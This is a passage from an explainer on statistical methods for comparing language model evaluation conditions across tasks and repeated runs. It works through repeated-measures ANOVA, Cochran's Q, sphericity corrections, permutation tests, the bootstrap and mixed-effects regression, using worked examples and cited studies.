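The unit of analysis does change the conclusion. Entering five identical reruns of the 100-task experiment as 500 separate pairs would raise F from 5.04 to 25.4, just as it inflates McNemar's statistic. Reporting only "a repeated-measures ANOVA" therefore omits the most important detail of the analysis, the number of independent observations.

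### Three or more conditions

Repeated-measures ANOVA can compare more than two conditions, unlike McNemar's test and the paired t-test. With k conditions, the condition sum of squares has k − 1 degrees of freedom and the residual has (N − 1)(k − 1), but the calculation is otherwise the same as for two conditions. The null hypothesis is that all k conditions have the same average success probability.

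Mandujano Reyes used repeated-measures ANOVA to compare six open models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions once, and accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Each question served as one subject in the analysis. The result was F = 4.45 with 5 and 7,480 degrees of freedom, and a p-value of 0.0005.

An ANOVA that ignored which question each answer belonged to gave F = 2.90 and p = 0.013. The differences between the models are the same in both calculations, so the repeated-measures F is higher only because removing question difficulty reduced the error term by about 35%.

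With one answer from each model per question, the researcher cannot separate prediction noise from real differences in which questions suit which model, so both end up in the residual. Both belong in the error term when testing the average null, but testing whether the models have different strengths requires several runs per question.

A significant F shows that at least two conditions differ, but not which ones. Finding out requires comparing the conditions in pairs, and each comparison has its own risk of a false positive.

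Regression can provide much the same analysis. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* compares three conditions by predicting the success of each attempt from the condition, the model and the task. Including the task removes differences in difficulty, as ANOVA does. The study uses *clustered* standard errors, which allow attempts on the same task to be correlated and so deal with the choice of error term.

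### Cochran's Q for pass/fail outcomes

Cochran's Q is the counterpart of repeated-measures ANOVA for one pass or fail per task in each condition. Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, writes it as

Q = (k − 1)(k ΣCⱼ² − T²)/(kT − ΣRᵢ²)

Here Cⱼ is the number of tasks passed in condition j, Rᵢ is the number of conditions in which the model passed task i, and T is the total number of passes. The numerator grows as the differences between the conditions' totals grow. Only tasks with mixed results contribute to the denominator, because a task that passes everywhere adds k² to both kT and ΣRᵢ², and a task that fails everywhere adds nothing to either. If the null hypothesis is true, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

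With two conditions, Q is McNemar's chi-square. In the 100-task example, the totals are 62 and 73, so the numerator is 2 × (62² + 73²) − 135² = 121. The denominator is 270 − 245 = 25, so Q = 121/25 = 4.84.

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) works through an example in which three classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, classified the same 100 items. They got 84, 92 and 92 right. All three were right on 80 items, exactly two on 11, exactly one on 6, and none on 3.

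Q = 2 × (3 × (84² + 92² + 92²) − 268²)/(3 × 268 − (80 × 9 + 11 × 4 + 6 × 1)) = 256/34 = 7.53

The Q test, which the statistician William Cochran published in 1950, gives p = 0.023 with 2 degrees of freedom. Repeated-measures ANOVA on the same data gives F = 3.87 and p = 0.022, according to *ftest*, a page of documentation for Raschka's software library. In a passage that Raschka quotes, Cochran recalled that he had once or twice suggested the F test as an approximation for data made up of zeros and ones, without having looked into the matter.

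The close agreement follows from the algebra. With k conditions, the formula that links McNemar's test to ANOVA becomes

F = (N − 1)Q/(N(k − 1) − Q)

Mandujano Reyes recommends checking ANOVA on pass/fail scores with the *Friedman test*, which ranks the conditions within each task, and reports a Friedman statistic of 22.2 for the six models. When the scores are all zeros and ones, the Friedman test reduces to Cochran's Q. Entering 22.2 in the formula gives an F of 4.45, exactly the value from the ANOVA. The agreement shows that the F and chi-square distributions lead to similar p-values on a benchmark of this size, but it is not a second piece of evidence that the models differ.

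The chi-square approximation can fail when there are few tasks. *Fast Cross-Validation via Sequential Testing* (2012) reports Tate and Brown's rule of thumb that the table should have at least 24 entries. Tasks with uniform results do not affect Q, so it makes sense to count only tasks with mixed results. Raschka's example has 17 of those, with three entries each, for a total of 51. For tables with fewer than 24 entries, a researcher can calculate the exact distribution.

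Kozłowski's audit found misaligned rows in a project that compared ten combinations of model and prompt on chest X-rays. Each combination had a correct or incorrect label for each of 14 findings per X-ray study. The original analysis deleted missing labels separately for each combination and then cut all ten lists to the same length, so after the first gap a row could contain results for different findings or different patients. Kozłowski matched the rows properly and kept the 369 complete ones, which raised Q from 154.7 to 182.3.

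Kozłowski still does not treat the corrected value as evidence. The 369 rows come from only 30 studies of 28 patients, and results for different findings in the same X-ray are not independent. In addition, the two conditions meant to test different prompts for Claude both used the same third prompt instead, an error that could not be detected from any p-value.

### Crossing a tool with a prompt

A researcher who has both a new tool and a new prompt can test them in a *factorial design*, which includes every combination of the two. Each task then has four success rates. Suppose that the averages over the ten tasks are as follows (these numbers are invented too):

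| | Without the tool | With the tool | Effect of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| New prompt | 60% | 95% | +35 points |

The *main effect* of the tool is its average effect over both prompts, 27.5 points. The main effect of the prompt is 17.5 points, the average of 10 and 25. The interaction is how much more the tool helps with the new prompt than with the old one, 15 points.

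ANOVA tests each of these effects separately, and when both factors have two levels, every test is again a t-test on one number per task. For example, a task might pass one run out of five in the baseline, three with the tool alone, two with the new prompt alone and five with both. The tool added two passes with the old prompt and three with the new one, so this task contributes their average, 2.5, to the main effect of the tool and their difference, 1, to the interaction. For each effect, the researcher calculates this number for all ten tasks and tests whether the average is zero. Each effect has its own error term, because a tool may help by a similar amount on every task while its interaction with the prompt varies a lot between tasks.

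Testing the tool's effect separately with each prompt cannot replace the test of the interaction. The effect may be significant with the new prompt (p = 0.03) but not with the old one (p = 0.08) even if the two effects are almost identical, so these results don't show that the tool works only with the new prompt. McNemar's test can't be used for the interaction either, because the interaction for a task with single runs can be any whole number from −2 to +2, and a table of gains and losses has no cell for a difference of 2.

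Interactions also need careful interpretation because no success rate can exceed 100%. If the tool alone raises the rate from 50% to 90% and the prompt alone raises it from 50% to 80%, the two together cannot raise it by 70 points, so the interaction will be negative even if the tool and the prompt do not interfere with each other.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) compares how well a language model and a Bayesian method, which updates probabilities as data arrive, work out how a hidden system behaves. It scores both after different numbers of steps. The analysis focuses mainly on the interaction between method and number of steps, which shows whether the gap between the two methods widens or narrows with more steps. This is more informative than the average gap.

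Factorial studies often report how much of the variance each factor explains. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) does this for four design choices on five benchmarks. Its results are not independent because the settings reuse the same tissue slides, so the paper uses ANOVA only to rank the factors, not to test their significance. It measures importance with *omega squared*, which estimates the share of variance due to each factor, with a correction for small samples.

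An effect can explain a small share of the variance and still be large in practice. In the ten-task example, omega squared for the tool is (5 − 1.56)/(72 + 1.56), or about 5%, even though the tool raised the success rate by 20 points. The share is small because the tasks vary so much in difficulty. The same improvement would explain much more of the variance on tasks of more similar difficulty. *Expressing Social Emotions* concludes from its small shares of explained variance that the effects have little practical significance, but the difference in the original units would be a better guide to practical significance.

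*IMMBA* (Di Oliveira, Brom and Weigang, 2025) tests every combination of model, two randomness settings and two document retrieval methods, with people rating the answers from 0 to 10. These factors explain 23% of the variance in ratings, the choice of prompt explains 7%, and the remaining 70% is residual. The statistical model allows for some prompts getting higher ratings than others in every condition, but not for a retrieval method helping more on some prompts than on others. Any such variation goes into the residual along with the noise between answers. The same omission gave p = 0.009 instead of 0.11 in the ten-task example. With thousands of answers to a limited set of prompts, it could make the evidence that an effect holds for new prompts look much stronger than it is.

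### Choosing what plays the part of a person

The researcher chooses what to enter as subjects in a repeated-measures ANOVA. The test treats these subjects as a random sample, so its conclusion extends to other subjects of the same kind. In Mandujano Reyes's comparison, the subjects are questions, so the result applies to similar questions. In the study of AI scientists, the subjects are random seeds. Running more seeds would make the comparison of the two methods more reliable for the systems tested, but would provide no evidence about other systems.

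*Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025) tests programs that identify arguments in text. Its ANOVA crosses two factors, the model and the random sample of data, and treats each pair of datasets as a subject. A significant difference between models should therefore hold for other pairs of datasets as well, which suits a paper about whether models generalise. However, if some pairs share a dataset, they are not fully independent, and the effective number of subjects is smaller than the number of pairs.

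*Responsible AI in Construction Safety* (Sammour, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses repeated-measures ANOVA to test whether a model's accuracy stays the same when it retakes an exam. The study gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o 385 multiple-choice questions from professional exams. It tested 16 configurations, each a combination of model, prompt and answer format, five times at temperature 0. In the ANOVA, the subjects are the 16 configurations and the conditions are the five successive attempts.

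Repeated-measures ANOVA cannot show that a model is reliable. If every configuration's accuracy rose or fell by ten points at random on each attempt, the ANOVA would count those changes as residual variation, the five averages would differ only by chance, and F would still be around 1. The ANOVA can detect only a shift that affects many configurations on the same attempt, such as one caused by the company updating the model between the third and fourth attempts. The standard deviation of each configuration's five scores would measure reliability directly. Sammour and colleagues also calculate how often a model changes its answer to the same question, which is much closer to what a user would want to know.

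## When do the assumptions of repeated-measures ANOVA fail?

Repeated-measures ANOVA assumes normality, equal variances and, with three or more conditions, sphericity. Success rates from five runs fit these assumptions badly because they can take only six values, are limited to between 0% and 100%, and vary less near those limits. Some of the resulting problems shrink as the number of tasks grows, but adding tasks doesn't fix violations of sphericity or the mistake of treating runs as the subjects.

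### Normality

With two conditions, repeated-measures ANOVA assumes that the per-task changes are normally distributed. The success rates themselves can cluster at 0% and 100% without violating this assumption, because the test uses only the differences. In the ten-task example, five of the changes are zero and the rest range from −1 to +4 passes, which looks nothing like a normal distribution.

Three of the five zeros come from tasks that the model always or never solved. Such tasks are common, and made up 93 of the 128 in *Contain, Conform, Compare*. They have little effect on the p-value. Adding ten tasks that the model fails every time in both conditions would reduce the average improvement from 20 points to 10, but it would also nearly halve the standard error, so the p-value would only move from 0.107 to 0.106.

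ANOVA also tolerates fairly skewed data. Blanca, Arnau and colleagues (2023), in *Repeated measures ANOVA and adjusted F-tests when sphericity is violated*, cite simulations with 10 to 300 subjects and three to eight conditions. When sphericity held, the test remained reliable with skewness up to 2.31, slightly more than that of an exponential distribution.

A sample of ten tasks can mislead when a tool has a large effect on a small share of tasks. Suppose a tool turns certain failure into certain success on 5% of all tasks and changes nothing else, so its average effect is 5 percentage points. A random sample of ten tasks has a 60% chance of including none that the tool helps, in which case every measured change is zero and the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0. Across all samples of ten tasks, the interval contains the true effect only 40% of the time, compared with about 93% for samples of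 300.

A similar pattern can cause false positives. If a tool adds 95 points on one task in 20 and subtracts 5 on each of the others, its average effect is zero. But 60% of ten-task samples contain only tasks that got worse, and with enough runs the test will show significant harm in nearly all of those samples.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same weakness in intervals for a single model's accuracy. The central limit theorem (CLT) says that averages of many independent values are approximately normal. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. On a benchmark of 20 questions about tool use, some intervals extended past 100%, and others had no width because the model got every question right or every question wrong. They advise against these intervals below "a few hundred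 datapoints", which is also a sensible threshold for the paired t-test if the results on most tasks never change.

### Unequal variance and ceilings

The standard error of a success rate from K runs is √(p(1 − p)/K), where p is the success probability. With five runs, it is 22 points at a success probability of 50%, 13 points at 90% and zero at 100%. ANOVA assumes that all these rates are equally noisy. *Engaging the stats-for-psycholinguistics literature*, a set of course notes, describes such differences in noise between conditions as a violation of the test's basic assumption.

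For two conditions, the violation is nearly harmless. In the ten-task example, the average variance between runs of the same task is 0.17 without the tool and 0.07 with it, because the tool raised several tasks to five passes out of five. The paired t-test doesn't assume that these variances are equal, because it directly estimates the variance of the changes, which already includes the noise from both conditions. The tasks don't need to be equally noisy either, as long as they are independent draws from the same population.

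A *ceiling effect*, where the baseline does so well that there is little room to improve, is harder to deal with. The model passed every run of tasks 9 and 10 without the tool, so the tool could not improve them, and task 8 could gain only one pass. If the baseline solves 95% of runs, even a perfect tool can add only 5 percentage points, so a small difference does not show that the tool is weak. Five passes out of five do not show that a task is at the ceiling, because a task with a 90% success probability passes all five runs 59% of the time. A *floor effect* is the reverse, where tasks are so hard that the model never passes in either condition.

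Researchers have long tried to correct for unequal variance with the *arcsine transformation*, which replaces each success rate with the angle whose sine is the rate's square root. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where rates vary less. The variance of the transformed rate is then about 1/(4K), whatever the success probability.

The approximation is poor with five runs and fails at the ends of the scale, where a task that always passes still has no variance. The transformation changes how much each gain counts, but it can't reveal improvements that the ceiling hides. The table compares it with the *empirical logit*, a version of the log-odds that *Analysing data from the psycholinguistic visual-world paradigm* uses for the same purpose. For Y passes in K runs, the empirical logit is log((Y + 0.5)/(K − Y + 0.5)).

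| | Success rate | Arcsine | Empirical logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from 2 to 3 passes | 20 points | 11.5° | 0.67 |
| Gain from 4 to 5 passes | 20 points | 26.6° | 1.30 |
| p-value in the ten-task example | 0.107 | 0.075 | 0.083 |

Both transformations lower the p-value because they give more weight to gains that end at five out of five. They also replace the average success rate with an average that is harder to interpret. Since the paired t-test doesn't need equal variances, there is little reason to transform success rates when comparing two conditions.

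### Percentage points or odds?

The choice of scale matters more for interactions. If a tool doubles the odds of success, a task at 50% rises to 67%, a gain of 17 points, but a task at 90% rises to only 95%. ANOVA on success rates would show an interaction, with the tool helping more on the harder task, while an analysis of odds would show the same effect on both. Conversely, a tool that adds 5 points to every task has no interaction in points, but it multiplies the odds by 1.2 at 50% and by 2.1 at 90%.

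The best-known case against using ANOVA on proportions is Jaeger (2008), *Categorical data analysis*, which argues that ANOVA can produce spurious results on categorical outcomes, even after the arcsine transformation. Its example comes from Inbal Arnon's study of how children process Hebrew relative clauses. ANOVA found an interaction with both raw and transformed proportions, but a *mixed logit model*, which predicts the log-odds of each response and allows for differences between people and between items, did not. Intervals can also include impossible values. *Mirror symmetry and aging* gives the example of a mean of 90% with an interval from 65% to 115%.

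Calling the interaction spurious assumes that log-odds are the right scale. A psychologist questioned this assumption in a letter to the statistician Andrew Gelman, who published it with a reply as *A psychology researcher asks* (2011). The psychologist quotes guidance that an interaction can be significant in log-odds but not in probabilities, or the other way round, and asks why a researcher who tests people many times should not analyse their overall performance, since that is the quantity of interest. Gelman thinks multilevel models, which include the mixed logit model, can completely replace ANOVA. He is relaxed about the outcome scale, and would use a normal model for continuous outcomes and a logistic one for binary outcomes.

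For language models, the better scale depends on what the comparison is for. A company that pays for every failed run cares about percentage points. A researcher who asks whether a tool helps equally on easy and hard tasks should check both scales and be wary of an interaction that appears on only one.

The choice of scale can even reverse the direction of an average effect. If half the tasks fall from 50% to 40% and the other half rise from 90% to 98%, the average success rate drops by 1 point while the average log-odds rises. The average null therefore needs a stated scale, but the per-task null does not, because a success probability that has not changed is the same on every scale.

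Older simulations suggest that ANOVA can work on raw passes and fails. Lunney's *Using Analysis of Variance with a Dichotomous Dependent Variable* (1970) found that the test works well with equal group sizes and at least 20 degrees of freedom for error, if the rarer outcome makes up at least 20% of the results. If that outcome is rarer, the test needs at least 40. A paired comparison has one fewer degree of freedom than it has tasks, so these thresholds suggest a minimum of 21 or 41 tasks. They are only a rough guide here because Lunney did not study repeated measures, but they are consistent with the 100-task example, where ANOVA and McNemar's test gave similar p-values (0.027 and 0.028).

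### Sphericity with three or more conditions

*Sphericity* means that the difference between two conditions has the same variance for every pair of conditions. With two conditions there is only one pair, so sphericity holds automatically.

Suppose the researcher in the ten-task example also tries a reworded prompt without the tool. It gives the same results as the baseline, except for one fewer pass on task 5 and one fewer on task 7. The three pairs then look like this:

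| Pair | Average difference (passes) | Variance of the differences |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and baseline | 1.0 | 3.11 |
| Tool and reworded prompt | 1.2 | 2.62 |
| Baseline and reworded prompt | 0.2 | 0.18 |

The variances are far from equal because rewording barely changed anything, while the tool's effects varied widely. The residual mean square is half the average of the three variances, or 0.985. The condition mean square is 4.13, so F = 4.13/0.985 = 4.20. With 2 and 18 degrees of freedom, p = 0.032.

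That p-value is too low. If the third condition were an exact copy of the baseline, F would be 3.21, the same as in the original comparison of two conditions. But it would have 2 and 18 degrees of freedom instead of 1 and 9, so the p-value would fall from 0.107 to 0.064 even though the copy adds no information.

The *Greenhouse-Geisser correction* multiplies both degrees of freedom by an estimate of *epsilon* (ε), which measures how close the data are to sphericity. Epsilon is 1 when sphericity holds and cannot fall below 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of conditions. With three conditions, the general formula in Blanca and colleagues reduces to

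ε = S²/(6Q − S²)

where S is the sum of the three variances and Q is the sum of their squares. In the example, S is 5.91 and Q is 16.6, so ε is 0.54. The degrees of freedom shrink from 2 and 18 to 1.08 and 9.74, and the p-value rises from 0.032 to 0.066. For the exact copy, ε is 0.5, which restores the original 1 and 9 degrees of freedom and the p-value of 0.107.

Blanca and colleagues simulated 10,000 experiments for each combination of three, four or six conditions, 10 to 300 subjects and various degrees of non-sphericity. When ε was below 0.7, the uncorrected test's false-positive rate exceeded 7.5% at every sample size. The Greenhouse-Geisser correction and the less strict *Huynh-Feldt correction* always kept the rate between 2.5% and 7.5%. If the two corrections lead to different conclusions, Blanca and colleagues recommend Greenhouse-Geisser when its estimate of ε is below 0.6 and Huynh-Feldt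 otherwise.

It makes more sense to apply a sphericity correction routinely than to check for sphericity first with *Mauchly's test*, which many textbooks suggest. The test is unreliable with non-normal data and misses small violations.

On large benchmarks, the correction may not change the conclusion. Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six models gave F = 4.45 on 1,497 questions. With six models, the lowest possible ε is 1/5, which would reduce the degrees of freedom to 1 and 1,496 and give a p-value of about 0.035. A researcher who mainly wants to compare each tool with the baseline can avoid the issue by running a separate paired t-test for each tool, since each test uses only the variance of the differences within its own pair.

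### Runs as subjects

Some researchers compute one benchmark average per run and then treat the runs as subjects. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* to test ReFeri, their method for picking the best of five answers from a language model. They compared it with two other selection methods on answers from three models, using 6,404 questions from seven benchmarks. For each of the six comparisons, they ran a paired t-test on the seven-benchmark averages from three runs. ReFeri was better in all six, with p-values below 0.05 in five and 0.055 in the other.

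The pairing is sound, because both methods in a comparison chose from the same five answers in each run. Lee and colleagues wanted to check that the gains were not due to sampling variation, and the test does that. But it measures only how repeatable the gains are on these questions. Each run contributes one number, the average over the benchmarks, so the test cannot detect whether the gains came from most of the questions or from a few.

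Using runs as the unit of analysis also wastes data. The experiment has thousands of questions, but three runs leave only two degrees of freedom, so a difference has to be 4.3 standard errors from zero to be significant. A paired test on the questions would include data noise and need only about 2 standard errors.

Wang explains that the spread across runs is enough to estimate the standard error when a fixed set of questions matters in itself, such as a driving theory test whose questions are public, or when prediction noise is much larger than data noise. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, Wang found that the standard error from data noise on SWE-bench Verified was only about a sixth of that from prediction noise with one run per task. Averaging runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise, so the more runs are averaged, the more a standard error based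 only on the runs understates the total. With three runs, it would be about 4% too small. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise, so a standard error based on three runs would usually be at most about a quarter too small.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists made a similar mistake with words. Herbert Clark named it the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* in 1973, using a thought experiment by Coleman from 1964 that *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells. Suppose people do equally well on nouns and verbs on a task such as spelling. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests volunteers on them, and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another picks different words and finds that people do significantly better on the verbs.

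Both results may be repeatable with new volunteers, but neither is evidence about nouns and verbs in general. The experimenters treated the words as a *fixed effect*, as if other words would give the same result, when the words were a random sample. Testing more volunteers would make both experimenters more confident without showing whether their results hold for other words.

Forster and Dickinson ran simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that tests which account for the sampling of only people or only words can, in extreme cases, have at least ten times the intended false-positive rate. If the intended rate is 5%, the actual rate would be at least 50%.

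Schuurman (2011) summarises a later reply to Clark, which is that careful experimenters match the words for difficulty or rotate them through the conditions, and that this makes the bias much smaller. A paired comparison of language models goes further by using exactly the same tasks in both conditions, so differences in difficulty cancel, but differences in how much the tool helps do not. If a researcher treats runs as subjects, tasks take the place of Clark's words, and extra runs take the place of extra volunteers.

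Ball and colleagues applied Clark's argument to GPT-4. They asked it to do simple jobs with one correct answer, such as counting, sorting and multiplying, usually with 500 trials per condition and about 37,000 responses in total. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to count how often a word appeared in a list of two different words. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| List length | Mango and peach | Airedale and aspidistra | Mango and peach, 70% mango | Mango and peach, list before question |
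|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0 | 91.2 | 70.2 | 96.6 |
| 15 | 61.2 | 53.6 | 31.8 | 88.6 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 29.6 | 30.8 | 76.2 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 43.6 |
| 40 | 12.6 | 7.6 | 17.6 | 21.0 |

Putting a ten-word list before the question raised accuracy by 7.6 points (χ² = 20.5, p = 0.000006), which is more than the usual 2.7-point margin of error for 89.0% on 500 trials. The same change added 28 points for 20-word lists. The ordinary chi-square test is appropriate because every trial used a new list, so the trials were not paired.

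The effects were also hard to predict. Attaching a name to each number in a list of 15 raised GPT-4's accuracy at finding the median from 53% to 90%, but lowered its accuracy at sorting the list from 95% to 36%. Ball and colleagues conclude that the usual margin of error is only a lower bound, because it accounts for the sampling of lists but not the choice of wording.

These scores are mainly of historical interest, since current models are far more capable, but the statistical point still holds for any experiment with a single prompt template. However, the study measured how wording affects accuracy, not how it affects the benefit of an intervention. If both conditions share a template, some of its effect cancels out when they are compared. To find out whether a tool also helps with other templates, the researcher has to test several and include the variation between them in the analysis.

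### Dropped and timed-out runs

A *balanced design* has the same number of runs for every task in every condition. Crashes and timeouts can unbalance it, and a pass rate over all the remaining runs can then be misleading. Suppose a model always passes an easy task and always fails a hard one, with or without a tool. Five runs of each give a pass rate of 50%. If four of the hard task's runs with the tool crash and the researcher drops them, five of the remaining six runs pass, and the rate rises to 83% even though the tool had no effect. Averaging within each task first and then across tasks keeps the rate at 50%, because each task still has equal weight.

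Averaging runs into a success rate discards the number of runs. *Analysis of categorical data from biological experiments with logistic regression* describes this problem in counts of moving animals, some of which wandered out of sight between counts. A rate of 100% from two runs is much weaker evidence than 100% from five, but a paired t-test gives them equal weight. A few missing runs make little difference. If many are missing, the test remains usable but is less efficient than a method that accounts for the number of runs.

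When the user enters individual runs into ANOVA and the design is unbalanced, variation due to tasks overlaps with variation due to conditions, so the sums of squares can depend on the order in which the user lists the two factors. If a task has no valid runs in one condition, standard repeated-measures software usually drops the task from every condition.

Mixed models can handle unequal numbers of runs, which is one reason *The effect of non-communicative eye movements on joint attention* gives for preferring them to ANOVA on averages. But neither method can correct the bias that arises when the missing runs would mostly have failed. Suppose that two of the five tool runs on task 8 had timed out and the other three had passed. If the researcher drops the timeouts, the success rate rises from 80% without the tool to 100% with it. If the researcher counts the timeouts as failures, the rate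 falls to 60% with the tool.

If a server outage affected runs in both conditions at random, the researcher can repeat those runs. Timeouts that the tool caused should count as failures, as with single runs, because repeating those runs until they succeed would bias the comparison in the tool's favour.

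## Which other tests handle few tasks, uneven runs or grouped tasks?

The paired t-test gave p = 0.11 for the ten-task example, but the test assumes normally distributed changes, and half of the changes were zero. A *permutation test* avoids this assumption by building its reference distribution from the data. For paired comparisons, the usual version is the *sign-flip test*.

### Flipping the signs

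If the tool makes no difference to a task, only luck decides which condition did better on it. Task 2 gained four passes, and it could just as easily have lost four. The sign-flip test applies this reasoning to every task:

1. Add up the changes on all the tasks.
2. Give each change a plus or minus sign in every possible combination, and add them up again each time.
3. Take as the p-value the share of combinations whose total is at least as far from zero as the real one.

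A change of zero has no sign to flip, which leaves five changes with sizes 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1 passes, and 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs. The real total is 10. One combination gives 12 (all plus), two give 10 (a minus on either of the 1s), and three give −12 or −10. These six totals are at least as far from zero as the real one, so the p-value is 6/32, or 0.19.

Ties account for much of the gap between 0.19 and 0.11. Four of the six combinations match the real total instead of exceeding it, and a mid-p version, which counts each tie as half, gives 4/32 = 0.125. Also, five non-zero changes can never produce a p-value below 2/32, or 0.0625, however large they are. The exact McNemar test has the same limit with five discordant pairs.

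The two tests share this limit because the exact McNemar test is a special case of the sign-flip test. With one run per condition, every non-zero change is +1 or −1, so flipping signs at random is equivalent to tossing a coin for each discordant pair. The sign-flip test therefore gives the same p-value as before on the 100-task example, 0.043.

With 50 non-zero changes there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, too many to list, so software draws a random sample of them. Kübler and colleagues use the formula (b + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of random combinations and b is how many of them have a total at least as extreme as the real one. Adding 1 to both m and b counts the real data as one of the combinations and prevents a p-value of zero.

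### What the word "exact" covers

The sign-flip test is exact if the two conditions are *exchangeable* on every task, meaning that swapping their results would not change the probability of any outcome. This holds under the per-task null if both conditions have the same number of runs. The test can fail badly under the average null, which is a weaker assumption.

This test and the t-test both fail on the earlier example of a tool that helps greatly on one task in 20 and slightly harms the rest, with an average effect of zero. In the 60% of ten-task samples that contain only harmed tasks, all ten changes are negative if there are enough runs, and the p-value is 2/1,024, or 0.002. The problem becomes smaller as the number of tasks grows. Kübler and colleagues write that their permutation tests control false positives at any sample size. For single passes and fails, that guarantee holds if the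 two models have equal average accuracy, but for graded scores the models must be exchangeable.

Uneven runs also break exchangeability. Suppose a task succeeds 90% of the time in both conditions, but the researcher has five baseline runs and only two with the tool. The observed pass rate rises by 20 points (from four out of five to two out of two) 27% of the time, but it almost never falls by 20 points.

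To test the per-task null, the researcher can instead reshuffle individual runs within each task, as the exact Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test does, and the result stays exact with uneven runs. On the ten-task data this gave a p-value of 0.018, about a tenth of the sign-flip p-value, so a paper that reports "a permutation test" also has to report whether it permuted runs or tasks.

### Graded scores

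Sign-flipping has a clear advantage over McNemar's test when answers can receive partial scores instead of only a pass or a fail. Kübler and colleagues demonstrated this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored each answer by how much of its wording overlapped with the closest correct answer, and tested whether two compressed versions of Llama 8B scored lower than the original. They then repeated the comparison with McNemar's test, converting the scores in two ways. First they counted an answer as a pass if it scored above 0.5, and then they counted only which model scored higher on each question.

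| Model | Average score | Sign-flip p | p from which model scored higher | p from a cutoff at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.2% | | | |
| 4-bit weights | 55.3% | 0.00001 | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| 8-bit weights | 58.2% | 0.0014 | 0.0018 | 0.047 |

These p-values are one-sided. The sign-flip test gave the lowest p-value for both models, though for the 8-bit model it was only slightly lower than the p-value from simply counting which answer scored higher. Counting gave a much higher p-value for the 4-bit model, presumably because it ignores the size of the differences, and that model's losses were larger than its gains. Kübler and colleagues recommend the sign-flip test for all scores that are not simply pass or fail.

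Averaging repeated runs also produces graded scores. Kübler and colleagues used the sign-flip test for the GPT-OSS comparisons described earlier, which had 24 runs per question. They also tested an 8-bit cache, which lowered accuracy by 0.16 points (p = 0.39), and a heavily pruned version, whose accuracy fell from 65.6% to 21.9%. The pruned version and the 32,000-token limit both had a p-value of 0.00001, the lowest the formula can give with 100,000 random combinations, although the pruned version's drop was six times as large.

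A permutation test also works for scores with no simple standard error, because the researcher only needs to recalculate the score after each swap. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) compared clean prompts with versions containing typical English learners' mistakes, and collected ten answers per item. One of their scores is the number of answers that match a stereotype minus the number that go against it, divided by the total of the two. On one benchmark, a Llama model's score rose from 17.3 with clean prompts to 25.2 when about 30% of the words contained errors. They tested such differences with a paired randomisation test, which swaps the two conditions at random in the same way.

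### Resampling whole tasks

A permutation test gives a p-value but doesn't directly give a confidence interval. The *bootstrap* gives an interval by treating the sampled tasks as a stand-in for the population they came from. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) describes repeated-run data as N independent inputs (here, tasks), each with k correlated runs. Because the tasks are independent but the runs within them are not, the researcher resamples whole tasks, as in the paired bootstrap that Kotawala simulated, and keeps all of each task's runs in both conditions. The researcher then calculates the average change in each of, say, 10,000 resamples and takes the middle 95% of those averages as the interval.

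Resampling the runs within each task as well as the tasks would count prediction noise twice, because each observed change comes from a limited number of runs and already contains that noise. In the ten-task example, this would inflate the standard error by about 16%. Resampling only the runs and keeping the ten tasks fixed would leave out data noise, so the interval would apply only to these ten tasks.

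The bootstrap is less reliable with small samples. For the ten tasks, its interval runs from 0 to 42 points, compared with −5 to 45 for the paired t-test. The bootstrap interval is about a sixth narrower because it doesn't account for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from only ten tasks. Its lower limit is also unstable, because 2.57% of all possible resamples have totals of zero or less, just above the 2.5% cutoff. With 10,000 random resamples, about one random seed in three would move the lower limit to 2 points, and the researcher would declare the tool effective.

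The bootstrap also can't draw kinds of task that are missing from the sample, so it is no better than the t-test when a tool helps on only a few tasks and the sample misses them.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for an average over many questions, because the usual standard error formula works just as well, and reserves it for complicated scores or sampling schemes. That seems right. For an average success rate, the paired t-test is simpler and safer when tasks are few. The bootstrap is more useful for a score such as pass^k, or for the ratio of two costs, where a formula would take some effort to derive. It also handles uneven runs, because resampling a task includes all of its runs, however many there are.

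### Mixed-effects logistic regression

The methods so far reduce each task to one number. *Mixed-effects logistic regression* uses the individual runs instead, so a task with few runs carries less weight. It predicts the log-odds that a run passes:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + uᵢ + (β₁ + vᵢ)x

Here p is the probability of success on task i, and x is 0 without the tool and 1 with it. β₀ is the log-odds of success for a typical task in the baseline, and uᵢ, the *task intercept*, is how much easier or harder task i is than the typical task. β₁ is the average effect of the tool, and vᵢ is how much its effect on task i differs from that average. The model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed numbers, β₀ and β₁, with random draws, uᵢ and vᵢ, made once per task from normal distributions. The software estimates the spread of those distributions.

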